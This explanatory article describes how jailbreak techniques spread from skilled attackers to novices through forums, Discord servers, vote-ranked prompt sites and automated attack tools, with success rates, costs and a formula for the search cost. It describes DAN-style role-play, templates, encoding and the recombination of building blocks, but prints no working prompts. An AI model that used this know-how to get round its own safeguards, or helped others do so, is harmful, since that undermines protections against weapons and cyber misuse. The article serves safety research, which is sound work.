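# Shared jailbreaks and attack tools: how expert techniques reach unskilled users of AI models

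## Jailbreaks, safeguards and attacker classes

A jailbreak is an input, or a way of prompting, that makes an AI model give help its safeguards are meant to block. Large language models, which run services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer questions and can now carry out long tasks on a computer. Knowledge that helps a microbiology student or a network engineer can also help someone spread a disease or break into a hospital's computers, so developers add safeguards against harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* describes these safeguards as technical interventions that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. Developers also use measures such as customer identity checks and account bans, which safety researchers commonly count as safeguards too.

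Getting past the safeguards of a leading model takes skill and often a lot of time, but the result is usually a piece of text or a program that people without that skill can use. Developers often argue that a model is safe to release because its safeguards hold against novices, while conceding that a determined expert might get through. Whether that argument is sound depends on how many of the experts' techniques reach novices and how long those techniques keep working.

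### The layers around a deployed model

The innermost layer is refusal training. A newly trained model will answer nearly anything, so the developer trains it further on examples of requests it should decline, then uses the judgements of people or other AI models to reward answers that fit the developer's policy. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of developers' practices by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, notes a weakness of this training, which is that it changes how the model behaves but leaves what it has learned in place. A model that declines a plain request may comply when the user rewords it, breaks it into steps or sets it in another context. Developers can train against each trick as it turns up, but too much of this training makes a model refuse ordinary medical questions.

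The strength of the layer varies considerably between models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. All the requests were attempted jailbreaks, so neither figure describes ordinary use. The 91.5% figure also gives little indication of how well the model withstands repeated attempts. If each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds of succeeding at least once in eight tries. Real tries are not independent, because a model that has learned to refuse one trick will tend to refuse similar ones, but the calculation shows why OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, also reports results by number of attempts. In that test, the model passes at *n* attempts only if it gives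 no unsafe help in any of them.

Developers protect models with classifiers, which are separate and often smaller models that check inputs and outputs. An input classifier can reject a request before the main model sees it. An output classifier can cut off an answer while the model is still writing it, so it may catch a harmful reply even when the user has disguised the question. Some developers also run probes, very small classifiers that read the model's internal activations instead of its text and need little compute. Frontier Model Forum reports that classifiers Anthropic trained specifically to defend against universal jailbreaks did so through thousands of hours of attempts by human testers. It is less confident about using a general model instructed to act as a judge. A user can split a harmful request into steps that each look innocent, or spread the steps over several accounts, and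 a judge that sees one piece at a time will pass them all. The obvious remedy is to consider context across conversations, which OpenAI says its safeguards now do better. Stricter settings catch more misuse but also block more legitimate users. Human reviewers judge doubtful cases better, but they are slow and have to read private conversations.

The remaining layers act on the customer. Developers keep logs, search them for patterns that a check on a single exchange would miss, and suspend or ban accounts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a full set of safeguards for an imaginary developer. Repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in egregious cases a report to the authorities. A ban is only effective if a new account is hard to get, so the developer makes customers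 prove their identity through a service such as login.gov, the US government's sign-in system. Someone with another person's identity documents can still get in, and the paper leaves illegal routes of that kind to expert judgement because paid testers cannot try them. Monitoring is also difficult because companies have to follow an enormous volume of activity and are wary of shutting out legitimate users, according to a 2026 New York Times article in The Indian Express.

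Developers also make safeguards stricter for some customers than for others. OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it rates as higher risk, and has initially limited the model's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. A reasonable worry is that this makes vetted accounts with looser safeguards worth stealing, because whoever holds one needs no jailbreak.

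An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in The Indian Express said of layered safeguards, "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others." This is true of a hosted service. OpenAI states that its jailbreak tests cover the main model alone, without the classifiers that run in production, so an attack with a high published success rate may still fail against the product. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lack this protection. The user decides whether any classifier runs, there are no accounts to ban, and as few as several dozen training examples can undo the refusal training. However, an attacker who uses an open-weight model gets a somewhat weaker one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year.

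### Ordinary and universal jailbreaks

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful prompts in eleven categories, from hate to indiscriminate weapons, first as written and then with known attack techniques applied, one message at a time. The attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. The share rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smaller models, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack, perhaps because they had learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. Attackers can also choose techniques that work better than average. Role-play, fill-in templates and wrappers (which enclose the request in some other format) were among the most effective, and one person can write a template for others to fill in. Maple and colleagues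 did not publish their prompts and templates, to avoid handing them to attackers.

A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or hacking, without fresh work for each. Clymer and colleagues define it more strictly, as a procedure that is automatic or trivial for a person to carry out and that turns any question into an input that draws the same answer an unrestricted model would give. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of attempts in at least one domain of misuse. By that standard, its testers found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

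Universal jailbreaks matter most for harms that need many answers. Someone with no training who wanted to make a pathogen would have questions for weeks about what to obtain, how to handle it and why the last step failed. Suppose the project needs answers to 100 blocked questions and each one takes two hours of coaxing. The evasion cost, meaning the time an attacker spends getting past safeguards to have a given number of requests answered, is then 200 hours, and each failed try adds an entry to the logs that lead to a ban. With a universal jailbreak, the hundredth answer takes about as much effort as pasting in the question. Where one or two answers are enough to do the damage, any jailbreak will do, and Clymer and colleagues accept that it is hard to argue that safeguards are sufficient against such harms.

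### Uplift, baselines, red teams and safety cases

An answer that a model should have refused does not cause harm by itself. The usual measure of its contribution to harm is uplift, which is how much more an attacker achieves with the model than with the other means available. Clymer and colleagues express uplift as the risk with the safeguarded assistant on the market minus the risk with no assistant.

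The second term is the baseline, which is what the attacker could do anyway with search engines, textbooks, existing tools or another developer's model. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity knowledge tasks as novices with ordinary internet search. The gap would probably have been smaller if the comparison group had been allowed to use a downloadable model, even with the same leading models. Zhang complains that developers rarely agree on such assumptions, so laboratories that seem to measure the same risk are often using different baselines.

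A red team is a group that a developer pays to attack its system and find weaknesses before others exploit them. What the team finds depends on who its members are and how much time and money they have, so a result like "no universal jailbreak found" applies only to that team and budget.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Other industries have long used them. The writer starts with a broad claim, such as that risk from misuse of the model stays below a given level, and breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to check by a test or expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues give a complete worked example for misuse, which includes the claim that the red team is more competent than the novices it represents.

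### Two kinds of skill

No safeguard stops every attacker. An intelligence service can hire specialists, buy accounts in bulk or try to steal the model, and a developer that had to promise safety against such an opponent could release very little. Safety arguments therefore cover only some classes of attacker, defined by skill, money, time and access. Clymer and colleagues build their argument around the novice, a person with little or no experience in the harmful field and less than $30,000 to spend.

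Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in the safety policies of twelve developers. Amazon's policy refers to "a non-subject matter expert" for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's refers to anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Magic, a small AI company, is far more specific, describing a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker. Nearly all the descriptions define attackers by their knowledge of the harmful field or their resources. Only the policy of G42, an Emirati company, mentions techniques for handling a model, such as prompt engineering.

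That leaves out half of what an attacker needs. Subject skill is skill in the harmful field itself, and attack skill is skill at getting past a model's safeguards. A trained virologist who has only used a chatbot to draft letters can judge whether a laboratory protocol would work, and could carry it out, but does not know what to try when the model declines her question. Most of the policies would still count her as an expert. A hobbyist practiced at getting past chatbots' refusals could get the answer but could not tell whether it was any good. Zhang's own scheme scores the two skills separately, so it can describe both people.

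Others can also benefit more easily from the hobbyist's skill than from the virologist's. Much of what the virologist knows is tacit, gained through hands-on practice and from seeing experiments fail, and scholars of weapons programmes whom Zhang cites regard this kind of knowledge as a binding constraint on such programmes. The hobbyist's skill produces a string of text that he can send to the virologist, who can use it without acquiring any of his ability.

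### Finding an attack and copying it

Finding a jailbreak takes far longer than copying one. Against the best-defended models, professional testers can spend thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If discovery takes *F* hours and copying takes *c*, then *n* people working alone spend a total of *nF* hours, while *n* people who share one discovery spend *F* + *nc*. If *F* is 200 hours, *c* is five minutes and *n* is 1,000, sharing cuts the total from 200,000 hours to about 283, or 17 minutes per person. The person who finds the jailbreak need not belong to the group or share its aims. Clymer and colleagues point out that people who find and share jailbreaks may have no harmful purpose themselves, and that novices who do have one can then use those jailbreaks.

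A class of attackers defined by skill can gain an ability without any member learning anything. A developer's careful testing may correctly show that novices cannot get a model to help with a dangerous project. If somebody posts a working jailbreak the next day, the same novices can get that help, even though they have no more education or money than before and still fit the definition of a novice.

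Expert techniques have been reaching unskilled attackers in computer security for decades. Finding a flaw in widely used software and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it, is specialist work, but running a published exploit can take a single command. Professionals disparagingly call people who do only that "script kiddies". STIX 2.1, a standard language for sharing information about threats, includes a scale of attacker sophistication. According to Zhang, the scale runs from using existing tools without understanding them to discovering and exploiting unknown flaws. Zhang's adaptation for AI puts prompting a model through its ordinary interface at the lowest level and assigns the ability to bypass safeguards to more sophisticated actors. This overlooks people at the lowest level who can bypass safeguards with a copied jailbreak.

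Defenders fix jailbreaks differently from software exploits. A software company issues a patch and waits for millions of owners to install it, whereas the operator of a hosted model can update one system and protect every user at once. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that updates its model and classifiers every 24 hours with newly found jailbreaks. However, a software patch removes a specific fault, while retraining only makes a model less vulnerable to a family of inputs that nobody can define exactly. Fast patching also gives people who discover jailbreaks a reason to keep them secret. The Indian Express reports that some hoard new jailbreaks so that they can use them before companies block them, while other methods circulate widely online. No operator can patch the copies of a model that people have already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on a given copy today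 will keep working for as long as anyone keeps the file.

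## How jailbreak prompts spread through online communities

People began sharing jailbreaks for ChatGPT as soon as OpenAI released it in November 2022. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tracked that sharing for a year. Its title comes from the best-known early jailbreak, "DAN", which told ChatGPT to play a character that ignored its rules. The models tested are long out of date, and so are the success rates, but the study shows in detail how a prompt gets from its author to somebody who could not have written it.

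The researchers collected posts from December 2022 to December 2023 from 14 sources. These were three forums on Reddit, a public discussion site; six servers on Discord, a chat platform whose groups people join through invitation links; three prompt-sharing websites; and two existing datasets. The researchers found 15,140 prompts, including 1,405 jailbreaks. They relied mainly on the labels users had attached to their own posts.

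### Invention and testing

The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which posted only one. Shen and colleagues conclude that most authors were amateurs whose prompts were unreliable. Commenters often argued about whether a new prompt worked, so the first readers did the testing that the author had skipped.

A small group of 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. If none of the prompts overlap, these 3.5% of accounts contributed about 250 prompts, or roughly 18% of the collection. The busiest account shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers between February and October 2023. It quickly adapted prompts written for GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard, and anyone who copied its prompts benefited from its eight months of practice.

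To find variants of the same prompt, Shen and colleagues compared the wording of every pair of prompts, linked the pairs that were similar enough, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into 131 clusters. The paper calls these clusters "communities", but they are groups of similar texts, not people. About 91% of the clusters had fewer than nine prompts, and these typically involved two accounts and two sources and lasted 42 days. The eleven larger clusters averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days.

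Shen and colleagues suggest that people copy and adapt the prompts that work, while the rest disappear. Their tests support this only weakly. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, prompts from the large clusters succeeded 68.5% of the time, and a sample from the small clusters succeeded 64.4% of the time. Because the gap is so small, whether a prompt spread must have depended a good deal on who posted it and where.

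### Votes as a filter

JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023 to 2024, had users vote on jailbreak prompts rather than argue in comments about which ones worked. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, used archived copies of the site to reconstruct how its prompts rose and fell. Anyone could submit a prompt, which the site listed after a brief check. Logged-in users voted for prompts that worked and against those that failed, and the site ranked prompts by votes for minus votes against. Nearly all the prompts were templates with a marked gap for the user's own question. A novice could take the top one, fill in the gap and paste the result into ChatGPT.

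Votes on shared jailbreak prompts spare unskilled users from having to judge which to try. If a tenth of the prompts in a collection work, a user who picks at random can expect to try about ten before one succeeds. A good ranking brings the expected number of tries close to one.

Piet and colleagues turned this into a simple model of who uses which prompt. If prompt *i* has *v* net votes, a novice picks it with probability *v* divided by the sum of the net votes of all prompts with a positive score. Experienced users follow the same rule, but with the rate at which a prompt is gaining votes in place of its total. Suppose three prompts have 600, 300 and 100 net votes, and have gained 5, 0 and 45 today. Novices choose the third prompt 10% of the time and experienced users choose it 90% of the time. The model is an assumption, since votes don't record which prompts visitors copied, but it captures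 a weakness of the ranking. Votes accumulate while the target model changes, and a prompt that was popular in the spring keeps its place until enough people return to withdraw their votes.

### Copying and decline

The earliest jailbreak in the DAN cluster was posted on 8 January 2023 in a Reddit forum for prompt tips. About a month later, variants began appearing in other Reddit forums and on Discord. Clusters tended to reach websites last, an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. This delay mattered little to people who only visited the websites if the prompt kept working for months.

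Prompt-sharing websites became a more important source of jailbreaks during 2023, and from September they supplied more than 75% of newly shared ones. On sites such as FlowGPT, users began to offer models with a jailbreak already applied, so visitors no longer had to paste one in themselves.

Shen and colleagues tested the prompts with 390 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited. They asked each question five times with each of 55 prompts from the large clusters, and counted an attempt as successful only when the model answered the question. They also tested 129 prompts from the smaller clusters, and repeated the tests on three dated snapshots of GPT-3.5.

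| GPT-3.5 version | Question asked plainly | Large clusters, average | Large clusters, best prompt | Small clusters, average | Small clusters, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The model answered so many plain questions because the 13 areas include legal opinions and political lobbying, which it discussed freely. On illegal activity, the March version answered 5.3% of plain questions and 51.7% of questions with a jailbreak attached.

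Between June and November the prompts became much less effective. A typical public jailbreak now did worse than asking directly, and the model refused even a simple sum when it was placed inside one of the old prompts. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that detected the prompts themselves. A jailbreak posted in January 2023 may therefore have had an exposure window, the time between an attack becoming available and being blocked, of up to ten months. This figure is rough because the study covers only three versions of the model and OpenAI may have changed the public chatbot in between. The block was also easy to evade, since small changes in wording raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, usually within ten tries.

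The last two rows also show that some obscure prompts kept working better than the well-known ones. In November the best prompt from the large clusters succeeded less than half the time, while three from the small clusters, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Perhaps OpenAI had trained its safeguard on the prompts that circulated most. If so, a novice who chose a popular prompt was choosing one of those most likely to be blocked, and he would have had to search for the ones that still worked.

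### Public prompts on the models of 2025

In *PromptTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with newer prompts and better-defended models. Their software monitored Reddit, Discord, GitHub (a site where programmers share code), X and security forums from January to May 2025. After they removed unreadable files and near-duplicates, 198 prompts remained. They rewrote each one in 71 ways, including translation, encoding, role-play and emotional appeals, and sent every version to nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

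Only 2.0% of the attempts produced harmful content. The rate was 2.8% for prompts from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit, 1.7% for the security forums and 1.3% for GitHub. It varied by model from 0.6% for GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Gasmi and colleagues attribute Discord's higher rate to live chat, which lets members test and revise a prompt together within minutes, but by their own statistical measures the differences between platforms are small.

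These figures are shares of attempts, not shares of prompts that work. Each of the 198 public prompts went through 639 attempts, in 71 versions on nine models. A 2% success rate could mean that four prompts worked every time and the rest never did, or that every prompt worked about 13 times. In the first case, a ranking that identified the four would give a novice a reliable jailbreak. In the second, no prompt is reliable, but a novice who kept trying would eventually get an answer. At 2% an attempt, someone who tried all 71 versions of one prompt on one model would have at most about a 75% chance of getting an answer, since similar attempts tend to fail together.

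Some of the rewriting must have ruined prompts that worked as posted. For example, prompts rewritten in a simple letter-substitution code succeeded in only 1.2% of attempts. The researchers classed 44.9% of replies as neutral, meaning partial or ambiguous, and some of those may have contained something useful.

The paper's figures also do not agree with each other. When Gasmi and colleagues sorted the prompts by their own risk score, they reported success rates of 11.27% for the low-risk group and 16.90% for the moderate-risk group. No prompt fell outside those two groups, so the overall rate of 2.0% cannot describe the same tests. Even the higher figures are far below the 68.5% of March 2023, although the two studies used different questions and different rules for success. Both the overall rate and the group rates support the conclusion that a casual user who pasted one public prompt into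 a leading commercial model in 2025 would usually have failed, but they are much weaker evidence about a persistent user.

Most of what worked on one company's models did not work on another's. Only 16.9% of the rewriting methods had a success rate above 2% on more than one model family. In 2023, prompts written for ChatGPT worked well on several other companies' models. A novice in 2025 therefore needed a prompt that was recent and written for the model they were using.

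### Publishing and hoarding

The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it. By December 2025 it had more than 229,000, according to PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology news site, and Reddit banned it that month. The ban notice cited a rule that usually covers interference with Reddit's normal operation. That month, The Star (2025), a Kenyan newspaper, retold a WIRED investigation into a Reddit forum where a user had asked others to alter a photograph so that a clothed woman appeared in a bikini. Reddit told WIRED that its rules forbid nonconsensual intimate images and that it had banned the forum. The Star does not name the forum, but if it was r/ChatGPTJailbreak, Reddit may have been more concerned about the women in the pictures than about chatbot safeguards.

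X also changed its terms to forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026, and PiunikaWeb reports that GitHub was removing collections of prompts. Many users moved to Discord, and some to decentralised platforms that no single company controls. This makes prompts harder to find through a web search, because search engines do not index conversations inside Discord servers. Committed members are less affected. They have moved to the kind of platform whose prompts were the most effective in Gasmi and colleagues' tests, and developers will find it harder to watch them there.

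Some groups had kept their prompts private long before this. In the 2023 data, one cluster of prompts that Shen and colleagues named "Anarchy" stayed on Discord for 109 days before it reached any website and 142 days before it reached Reddit, five or six times the usual lag. The researchers found comments in which members explicitly asked one another not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

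Keeping a jailbreak secret makes it last longer but limits how many people can use it. A jailbreak that one person keeps private doesn't weaken a safety argument about novices, because no novice gets the prompt. A jailbreak posted on a popular website reaches many novices, but the developer can see it too. A semi-private group is more troublesome than either. Shen and colleagues found the Discord servers they studied through a public directory, so a beginner could have joined the same way and used the prompts for months, while a developer that monitored only Reddit and the websites would not have seen them.

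Other jailbreakers publish immediately and under a name. The best known, the pseudonymous "Pliny the Liberator", has broken the safeguards of ChatGPT, Grok and earlier versions of Claude. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with what it presented as some of its strongest protections, and within 48 hours he announced on X that he had got past them. *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026), a report by the Spanish-language news site Infobae, presents this as his own claim. The claim is consistent with the *AI Security Leaderboard* testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak for the model, because getting answers to some blocked questions is much easier. The method he described combined several techniques, which makes it harder for a casual reader to reuse than the DAN prompt, which was a block of text to paste.

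Infobae, citing Time magazine, reports that he began sharing his techniques after several companies ignored flaws he had reported to them privately. He argues that people need to see the risks before malicious users exploit them. Publishing has also brought him recognition he would not have received if he had kept his jailbreaks secret. The investor Marc Andreessen has given him money, and OpenAI has worked with him to strengthen its safeguards.

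Pliny also runs a Discord group of more than 20,000 members who develop new jailbreaks together. The group's prompts are hard to classify as either published or hoarded. They are hardly secret, since 20,000 people can read them and a developer could presumably have an employee join. But beginners in the group can also ask other people for help when a prompt stops working, which they could not do with a website.

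### What public counts miss

Counts of public jailbreak prompts can overstate how many are universal, meaning they work with any harmful question. To train a jailbreak detector, Piet and colleagues took 3,219 entries marked as jailbreaks from the collection behind *Do Anything Now*, a larger pool than the 1,405 in the original paper. After they removed duplicates, 2,674 remained, and only about 900 of those, or a third, were universal jailbreaks. More than a thousand were long role-play scenarios, all from FlowGPT, written to get explicit stories from weakly defended models.

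In other respects the counts are too low. Gasmi and colleagues covered only English-language public forums. They monitored X, where Pliny announces his jailbreaks, but their breakdown of the 198 prompts by source includes none from there. None of the prompts scored above 47 out of 100 on their risk scale, and the researchers suggest that people keep the most serious attacks in private research or criminal forums. That is plausible, but the lack of severe prompts in public is weak evidence that they exist in private. High scores may also be hard to reach because community adoption makes up a third of the scale.

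A count of posts also doesn't show how many people used a prompt. Conversation logs are better evidence of that. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) examined a large set of them and found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even among members of communities devoted to jailbreaking. The models' replies also became less toxic over time. The researchers conclude that ordinary users have reached a limit in how ingenious their attempts are, and that defences are getting ahead of them.

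A jailbreak's complexity is a doubtful measure of its danger. DAN was a simple idea, and it worked for months. Shen and colleagues also found that longer prompts were not reliably more successful, even though jailbreak writers kept lengthening them through 2023. An average over a huge number of conversations would also barely change if a few skilled people used a private technique. The researchers acknowledge that more sophisticated jailbreaks could exist. They add that academic research may be the only source of truly new and complex ones, in which case a published paper could spread an attack that no online community would have invented.

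## Automated attack tools and the skill they replace

A novice who copies a jailbreak from a forum usually cannot repair it once the developer has blocked it. An automated attack tool stays useful longer because it produces new jailbreaks. The user names a target model and supplies a list of harmful requests, and the program writes prompts, sends them to the model and keeps the ones that get an answer. The skill, money and access the user still needs depend on how the program finds its attacks.

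### How the tools find attacks

The simplest tools recombine known techniques. The builder of such a tool collects a library of parts, such as fictional settings, document formats and ways of disguising text, and the program joins them into complete prompts and tries each in turn. The program sets the combinations in advance, so a refusal doesn't change what it tries next. The user needs an account with the target model, money for the queries and enough computing knowledge to run a script. Most of the attack skill goes into building the library. AI developers block prompts that circulate widely, so the builder has to work out why an old prompt succeeded and write a new one on the same principle.

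Other tools work by trial and error, changing a prompt a little at a time and using the target's responses to decide which changes to keep. Some calculate the changes from the model's internals, which an attacker can only do with an open-weight model. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, note that many of the resulting strings are gibberish, which makes them easy for a filter to detect. Tools that attack a hosted model see only its responses, so they need a great many queries, which cost money and leave a trail of refusals on the account. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an automated attack that beat two of the strongest deployed classifiers. The attack took months to develop, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with help, and the test accounts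 were exempt from bans.

A tool can also use a second language model to carry out the attack. The user gives instructions in ordinary language, and the attacker model writes the messages, reads the refusals and tries again. The user needs either a commercial model that accepts the job or a computer powerful enough to run an open-weight model without its refusal training. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes attackers with only a billion parameters that jailbroke far larger models. Researchers needed machine-learning skill to train those attackers, but users don't need it to run them.

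Before tools automated the process, people were already asking models to help write jailbreaks. *Summon a demon and bind it*, a study of people who attack language models, describes an earlier experiment in which 92 participants tried to jailbreak models, some of them with a model's help in writing the prompt. Participants without technical training succeeded, although those who rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to do better.

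### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit, measured how far an attacker can get just by recombining techniques. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, it assembled 67 building blocks, taking most of the ideas from published papers, public code repositories, forums and chat servers, and developing a few itself. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, 21 add supporting material such as a persona, 17 change the form of the text or turn it into an image, and six are follow-up messages that the program sends after the model's first reply. They can be put together in more than 100 million valid combinations. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates that a person could find the building blocks of some successful jailbreaks in about fifteen minutes of web searching.

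The researchers tested 1,000 combinations that a program drew at random and 500 that one experienced red-teamer composed, choosing parts that tend to work in practice. Both sets used the 23 request-carrying blocks in roughly equal shares, so the expert could not rely mainly on a favourite block.

The test set had 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half asked for specific technical content without stating a purpose, and half were plainly harmful. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it for any model and domain where it failed on more than half. They tried the remaining combinations on 24 new requests and applied the same rule. They then tested combinations that passed both rounds on all 72 requests, and applied the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak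 to that final round.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also yielded none. But newer models were not always harder to break. Grok 4.5 withstood the biological attacks that had worked on Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in each of the other four domains.

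Neither set contained a universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models in the table. Filters that screen requests before they reach the model probably explain much of this. When the researchers sent the requests without a jailbreak, Google's service blocked at least 97% of the biological ones before they reached Gemini and almost none of the others. Grok's service blocked more than 80% of the biological requests and far fewer in other domains. Such filters cannot fully explain the results for the stronger models. OpenAI's service let nearly all the plain chemical requests through to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet the model still resisted the jailbreaks in that domain, so its refusal training or checks on its output must have stopped them.

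### What a jailbreak costs

The $58 and $278 are averages, which the researchers calculated by dividing what they spent on random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. This implies that they spent about $3,650 on Grok 4.5 (63 jailbreaks at $58 each) and about $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 at $278 each). For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain alone, the average was $24. In its announcement, FAR.AI claims that $58 bought an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every domain. That overstates the result, because a jailbreak counted towards the average if it worked in just one domain, and according to the technical report, the researchers found no universal jailbreaks in biology.

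An attacker needs one jailbreak, not 63, and has to know that it is reliable. The jailbreaks may also be variations on a few ideas, in which case they give the attacker fewer independent chances than their number suggests. An appendix to the leaderboard therefore estimates the cost differently. It imagines an attacker who takes combinations from the pool in random order and tries each on eight requests. If at least four succeed, he tests that combination on up to 103 requests in total, and he stops at the first one that passes. The figure of 103 comes from a standard statistical calculation. It is the number of trials needed to tell a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting the worse one and a 20% risk of rejecting the better one. The expected cost is

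cost = *c* × (8 + 95*s*) × *N*/*W* × *R*

where *c* is the price of one request, *s* is the share of combinations that survive the first eight, *N* is the size of the pool, *W* is the number expected to pass both tests, and *R* is a correction of at least 1 that grows as the successful combinations become more alike.

Suppose a request costs five cents, a tenth of the combinations pass the first test, and 20 of the 1,000 would pass both. The attacker sends an average of 17.5 requests per combination and tries 50 combinations, for a total of 875 requests, or about $44. If the successes are so alike that *R* is 2, the cost rises to about $88. Without the first test, the attacker would send 103 requests per combination, and the cost would be nearly six times as high.

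By this method, a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206, depending on the domain, and one for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs between $307 and $581. The $206 figure, for Grok in the cyber domain, is more than eight times the $24 average. The models ranked in the same order under every method and setting the researchers used.

The formula gives an infinite cost when the search finds nothing, because *W* is then zero. In that case, the researchers use a statistical limit called the rule of three. If none of *N* independent tries succeeds, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/*N*, because a higher rate would produce *N* straight failures less than 5% of the time. Setting *W* to 3 therefore gives an average search of at least *N*/3 combinations. For a pool of 1,000, that is about 333 combinations, and the cost of testing them is the lower bound of $14,200.

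This bound mostly reflects the size of FAR.AI's search, since a larger search that also found nothing would have raised it. The same $14,200 appears for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, although the companies charge different prices for their models. It is also a bound on the average cost, although the leaderboard describes it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If the true average cost were exactly $14,200, an attacker who spent $1,420 would have about a one in ten chance of success. The novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has up to $30,000, which would cover the full $14,200.

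All these figures leave out other costs. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and the researchers caution that, for anyone without it, the figures are useful only for comparing how hard the models are to break. Building the toolkit took people who understood jailbreaks and could program. Part of the work also depended on a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which helped write the test requests and the reference answers for checking replies. The formula also omits the cost of replacing banned accounts, and a customer who sent thousands of requests about explosives through an ordinary account would probably need several replacements.

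### What the expert added

Expert guidance raised the share of combinations that were universal jailbreaks from 6.3% in a random set to about 77% for Grok 4.5, and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The counts rose from 63 to 385 and from 18 to 231, even though the expert's set was half the size. The expert's jailbreaks were also more likely to work in three or more domains. A press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), adds the two sets together despite their very different success rates, and reports 448 "distinct" jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These totals count near-duplicates separately, which the appendix avoids.

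The expert and the random search tended to succeed against the same combinations of model and domain. The researchers ranked the ten combinations for Grok and Gemini by average success rate, once for the expert's attacks and once for the random search's, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical order. They conclude that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already found. If so, a developer could find most of its weak areas with an inexpensive automated test, and an unskilled attacker with the tool would find the same weaknesses as the expert, but more slowly.

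The correlation doesn't fully support that conclusion. It is based on ten pairs, and both sets drew on the same 67 blocks, so the expert had little chance to find a weakness that the library could not reach. Someone free to write new blocks might have found others. The expert also assembled a single set for all the models, and the researchers expect that tuning it to each model would have produced more jailbreaks.

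Within the library, the expert's advantage came mainly from knowing which blocks to choose. The expert repeatedly used a handful of effective blocks and left out those that did nothing or made the attack worse. A list of the effective blocks would pass on much of that knowledge to an unskilled user. Such a user could even work out the list from the results of the random search, which varied the blocks independently and so showed how much each one helped. FAR.AI withheld details of the successful jailbreaks from the public report and gave companies an unredacted version.

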